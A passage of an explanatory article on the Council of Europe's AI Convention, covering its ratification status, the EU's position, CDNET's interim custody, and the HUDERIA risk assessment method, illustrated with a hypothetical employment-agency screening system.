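| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | European Union, Israel, United States |
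| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | – |
| 11 February 2025 | – | Canada, Japan |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | – |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | – |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | – |
| 2 September 2025 | – | Uruguay |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | – |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | – |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | – |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | – |

Only the EU had ratified the Convention, on 15 May 2026, during a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member, so four more were still needed, including the three from members.

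The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if the fifth ratification came in December 2026, it would not be in force until 1 April 2027.

Some trade sites have reported otherwise. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) stated that the treaty had passed the threshold and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. It listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified, but the United Kingdom and Norway had only signed, and France had not signed.

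Ratification can be slow when a country needs a new law first, as Switzerland does. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office dated 28 October, gives spring 2027 as the planned date for public consultation on the law. The draft is to include rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Parliament can consider it only after the consultation, so Switzerland will probably not ratify before 2028.

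### Why EU countries have not signed

The Convention is open to every Council of Europe member, but EU law keeps the 27 EU countries from signing it. The Council of the European Union's draft *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (July 2025) explains that because the treaty could affect the Union's common rules, "only the Union should become a party". The same rule had delayed the negotiations in 2022.

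Under the draft, the EU would carry out the treaty only through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, such as its rules on data protection, discrimination and product safety. EU countries would not need to write separate laws for it.

The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. EU governments gave final approval on 21 April through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), and ratification followed in May.

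If an EU country ratified, its ratification would count towards both the five required and the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the Convention makes no exception for EU countries. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each of its countries. Under the 2025 draft, if the other Parties refused, the European Commission should propose letting EU countries join alongside the Union.

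This is unlikely to help the treaty enter into force, because the Conference will settle its voting rules by consensus in the 12 months after that happens. The first three member ratifications will almost certainly have to come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Of these, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye had not signed. The other Parties may also find the EU's demand hard to accept. If the Conference had five Parties and the other four held one vote each, the EU would have 27 of the 31 votes.

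### CDNET as interim custodian

Until there is a Conference, the treaty is in the care of the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which succeeded the CAI on 1 January 2026. The Convention gives CDNET no powers. Signatories do not have to report to it, and it cannot issue the recommendations on interpretation that Article 23 reserves for the Conference.

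## HUDERIA, the committee's method for assessing AI risks

HUDERIA is a voluntary method for working out how an AI system could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and what to do about it. It is separate from the binding duty to manage risk under Article 16 of the Convention. The first plans for HUDERIA, made in 2021 and 2022, were much stricter than the guidance the CAI adopted on 28 November 2024.

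### From a fixed formula to open guidance

CAHAI's policy group outlined four steps in 2021: identify the rights a system could harm, assess the impact on them, check the arrangements for reducing risks and providing remedies, and keep monitoring the system. It asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to turn this outline into a working method. That September, Leslie, Burr and colleagues submitted a very detailed proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2021).

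Under the proposal, a project team would fill in a questionnaire whose template takes up about 130 pages. Software would sort the answers into moderate, major and prohibitive risk factors. A prohibitive factor, such as the lack of a legal basis for the system, meant that the team should stop. The software would also calculate a number for each possible harm:

risk index number = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

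Gravity and likelihood each ran from 1 to 4. The number of people affected added between 0.5 points (for up to 10,000 people) and 2 points (for more than a million). A total of 5 or less meant low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high.

The Turing team added severity and likelihood, partly to give severity more weight. Risk analysts more often multiply them. An unlikely but catastrophic harm to two million people scores 7 (4 + 2 + 1), and so does a very likely but less grave harm to 50,000 people (2 + 1 + 4). Multiplication would have given the first harm 6 ((4 + 2) × 1) and the second 12 ((2 + 1) × 4).

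*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) calls this addition the main problem with the model and warns against giving any factor unjustified weight. Addition is defensible as a precaution against rare disasters, but the weights were a matter of judgement, and Leslie and colleagues did not apply their own thresholds consistently. They describe a likely, "serious" harm to fewer than 10,000 people as high risk, although its score of 5.5 is moderate. But they wanted the formula only for a preliminary analysis, to decide how much further work a system needed. In the full assessment, severity would come first, and likelihood would be secondary or left out.

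In May 2022 the CAI's secretariat still expected the method to be part of the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022) places it in an appendix and begins it with a threshold test. Systems likely to pose significant risks would go on to a full assessment, which would have to address a set of questions. National authorities would supervise how companies and public bodies applied the method.

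The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) is instead stand-alone guidance without legal effect. It still starts with a check to identify the systems that need a full assessment, but users may adapt or skip any step. The committee dropped the obligation to address set questions, the supervision by national authorities and the scoring formula. Users may combine the risk factors with a formula, a matrix, a set of rules or their own judgement. The committee kept the Turing team's context analysis and stakeholder process, but not its "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a project has met its goals.

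The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adds the first working materials, which the CAI adopted in November 2025 and ministers approved the following February. They list risk factors, 17 areas of concern and the sectors where each is likely to matter. The Council of Europe describes them as neither best practice nor minimum standards. The whole edition is about 60 pages, less than half the length of the Turing questionnaire.

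### Four factors for judging a harm

HUDERIA's users judge each possible harm by four factors:

- **Scale** is how serious the harm would be.
- **Scope** is how many people it would affect and for how long.
- **Reversibility** is how far those people could return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one.
- **Probability** is how likely the harm is.

Severity combines scale, scope and reversibility. Users deal first with the most severe and probable harms, and also consider whether delay would make a harm harder to undo. They should judge each factor separately for different groups, because the same mistake can harm some people more than others. Wrongly refusing a benefit, for example, is worse for someone without savings.

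HUDERIA has no fixed weights, so two competent teams could rank the same harms differently. This makes the method adaptable, but also makes it easier for an organisation to choose the ranking that suits it.

### Context-based risk analysis (COBRA)

The Council of Europe gives the example of a regional employment agency that uses machine learning to filter and rank about 10,000 applicants a year for short-term public-sector contracts. The other details here are illustrative. Suppose the system learned from ten years of the agency's hiring decisions, and the agency plans to automatically reject the lower-scoring half of applicants.

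COBRA begins with background research. The agency's team records what the system is for, what data it uses, whom it could affect and who is responsible for each part of the work. The team then looks for risk factors in three areas:

- **Application:** Does the sector have a history of discrimination that the system could repeat?
- **Design and development:** Do the data represent the people who apply? Could some input stand in for sex, age or disability?
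- **Deployment:** Do recruiters know the system's limits, or would they simply approve its scores?

Next, the team maps the possible impacts. For public employment the working materials suggest six areas of concern, including privacy, equality and labour rights.

The last part of COBRA is triage. The team can end the assessment if harm is unlikely or insignificant. Otherwise it considers the "zero questions" about whether anyone should build or use the system at all. Would existing methods work as well? Would the system meet the agency's needs and treat different groups fairly? Are the data good enough? Does the agency have the staff and money to control the risks? Could someone misuse the system?

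The agency finds that its recruiters cannot read every application in time, which is a reason to consider the system. But past recruiters hired few people returning from a career break, and the system may have learned the same pattern. The team therefore continues to a full assessment.

### Stakeholder engagement

Consultation is optional. If the agency chooses to consult, the team first identifies people who face a disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable to harm or have little influence over the system. In this case, they might include parents returning to work, disabled applicants and the long-term unemployed. The team might also consult a trade union and the recruiters who would use the scores, because HUDERIA also covers risks to a system's operators.

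The team members then consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice, an exercise called "positionality reflection". People who have never been out of work, for example, may not see why a career break matters. Finally, they set objectives, choose a suitable method and carry out the consultation. An online survey, for instance, would miss applicants without reliable internet access.

Suppose the team interviews parents, who point out that the application form records every gap in employment. The team tests the system on old applications and finds that it marks down people with gaps, most of whom are women.

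### Risk and impact assessment

The team now examines how each harm could happen and judges it by the four factors. The entries in this table are illustrative.

| Factor | Unfair rejection after a career break | Leak of applicants' files |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | High: loss of a job and its income | Moderate: exposure of contact details and work history |
| Scope | About 900 people a year | Up to 10,000 people at once |
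| Reversibility | Low: the contracts go to others, and applicants may never learn why | Low: nobody can recall leaked data |
| Probability | High: the tests already show it | Low: the agency encrypts the files and limits access |
| Priority | First | Second |

The leak could affect about eleven times as many people, but unfair rejection would hurt each person more and is almost certain if the agency changes nothing. The Turing formula would probably have ranked the two risks in the same order. With a gravity of 3 for rejection and 2 for the leak, and the system affecting more than 10,000 people over several years, rejection would score 8 (3 + 1 + 4) and the leak would score 4 (2 + 1 + 1).

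The ranking depends on the facts. If the files included medical information about disabled applicants, a leak would be much more serious, and another team might reasonably treat both risks as urgent.

### Mitigation and repeated review

The mitigation plan uses four types of measure, in order of preference:

1. **Avoid** the harm. The agency removes employment gaps from the data, along with dates that reveal them, and retrains the system.
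2. **Mitigate** what remains. It ends automatic rejection and has trained recruiters review low-scoring applications.
3. **Restore** people's position. If the system has already rejected applicants unfairly, the agency considers them again for the next contracts.
4. **Compensate** them if no equivalent job is available.

The agency also deletes files it no longer needs, so that a leak would do less damage. The plan states who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, how applicants can seek a remedy.

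The team can then return to the zero questions. The Council of Europe sets no score at which a user must abandon a system, so the agency would be wise to set its own limits before it sees the results. It should drop the system if equally qualified women still get clearly lower scores after retraining, if the agency cannot pay for enough trained recruiters, or if a simple check of required qualifications would sort the applications about as well.

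Review continues until the agency retires the system. A new law, a security flaw, a change in the labour market or a new use of the system could make the earlier assessment out of date. For example, the agency would need to repeat the assessment if it started scoring its existing staff with the same software.

### Harm to democracy and the rule of law

For individual rights, assessors may consider both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. For democracy and the rule of law, the Council of Europe stresses widespread and lasting effects on people, institutions and society.

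A system can do this kind of damage without seriously harming any one person. A social media feed that slightly favoured one party would do very little harm to each user, but it could influence an election if millions of people used it. Assessors should also consider the combined effect of similar systems. A biased screening tool used by one agency mainly harms that agency's job applicants, but the same tool used by every public body could change who works for the state.

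Such effects are hard to measure. CAHAI's outline had used related rights as proxies for democracy and the rule of law. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* objects that it is difficult to benchmark the level of democracy or quantify an AI system's effect on it. The committee avoided false precision by not requiring a score. But assessors may still have to decide whether damage to public debate is more urgent than harm to individuals. The working materials give them examples and lists of relevant rights, but no way to compare the two.

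### Legal standing

Any state, public body or company can use HUDERIA, whether or not its country has joined the Convention. Parties can adopt all of it, adapt parts of it or use something else, as long as they meet the Convention's requirements on risk. The committee wanted HUDERIA to be compatible with other frameworks, including the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and the fundamental rights assessments under the EU's AI Act.

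The Council of Europe says that HUDERIA is not an aid to interpreting the Convention, and the 2026 working materials add that it "is not a means for implementing" the treaty. A completed assessment is therefore useful evidence that a state has taken care, but it does not prove that the state has met its duty under Article 16. As a result, the most detailed guidance has no legal force, and Article 16, which is binding, remains general.

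### Use so far

About 100 participants from 30 countries attended the HUDERIA Academy in June 2025. This suggests some interest in the method, but it is not evidence that organisations have used it in their decisions.

The most detailed published pilot is by Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*. They examined a tool from Seoul National University that shows which genes contribute most to a person's estimated genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. The seven-member group that applied HUDERIA included a Council of Europe official who worked for the CAI and then CDNET. The group combined HUDERIA with Z-Inspection, an existing process for assessing AI through discussion among specialists.

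The group had ChatGPT draft answers to the COBRA questions, then reviewed them. The drafts raised some issues that had not come up in earlier discussions, but they contained errors and generalities and needed substantial revision. Review was harder because no one in the group could explain ChatGPT's answers or felt responsible for them. The group settled on four main concerns: physical and mental integrity, privacy, discrimination and children. For example, the tool being assessed relied on Korean and Japanese data and might work less well for other people.

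*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In a small pilot, leading language models often did poorly at identifying human rights issues, which is much of what COBRA requires. The paper points out that HUDERIA has no empirical basis for judging whether a model can reason about the rights involved, including when an organisation uses the model to do the assessment.

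Beuthan and colleagues concluded that the diabetes tool was not ready for clinical use, mainly because of problems with accuracy and accountability. They drew on medical and technical reviews as well as HUDERIA, so the pilot does not show that HUDERIA was decisive. No published results yet show that it has changed a decision to build, buy or drop an AI system.

### Accountability and participation

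In 2021 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the research institute Data & Society warned that the method needed real accountability and participation by the people affected. The adopted text covers both in some detail. Under it, consultation should be inclusive and accessible, organisations should publish their findings, and specific people or units should be responsible for each measure.

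However, all of this is optional. The Council of Europe leaves the form of consultation to the authorities or the project team, so an organisation can decide not to consult the people its system might harm. HUDERIA also does not require an outside body to check the results. The supervision planned in 2022 would have helped. So would the oversight board that the Turing proposal recommended for some large and long-lasting projects, with representatives of those affected.

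Because the method is voluntary, the warnings remain justified for high-risk systems unless governments add their own requirements. Full consultation would be excessive for a low-risk system, but a state could, for example, make it compulsory for systems that screen job applicants and let its oversight body inspect the assessments. The April 2026 edition still lacked the detailed materials on whom to consult and how, which were left for CDNET to write later that year.
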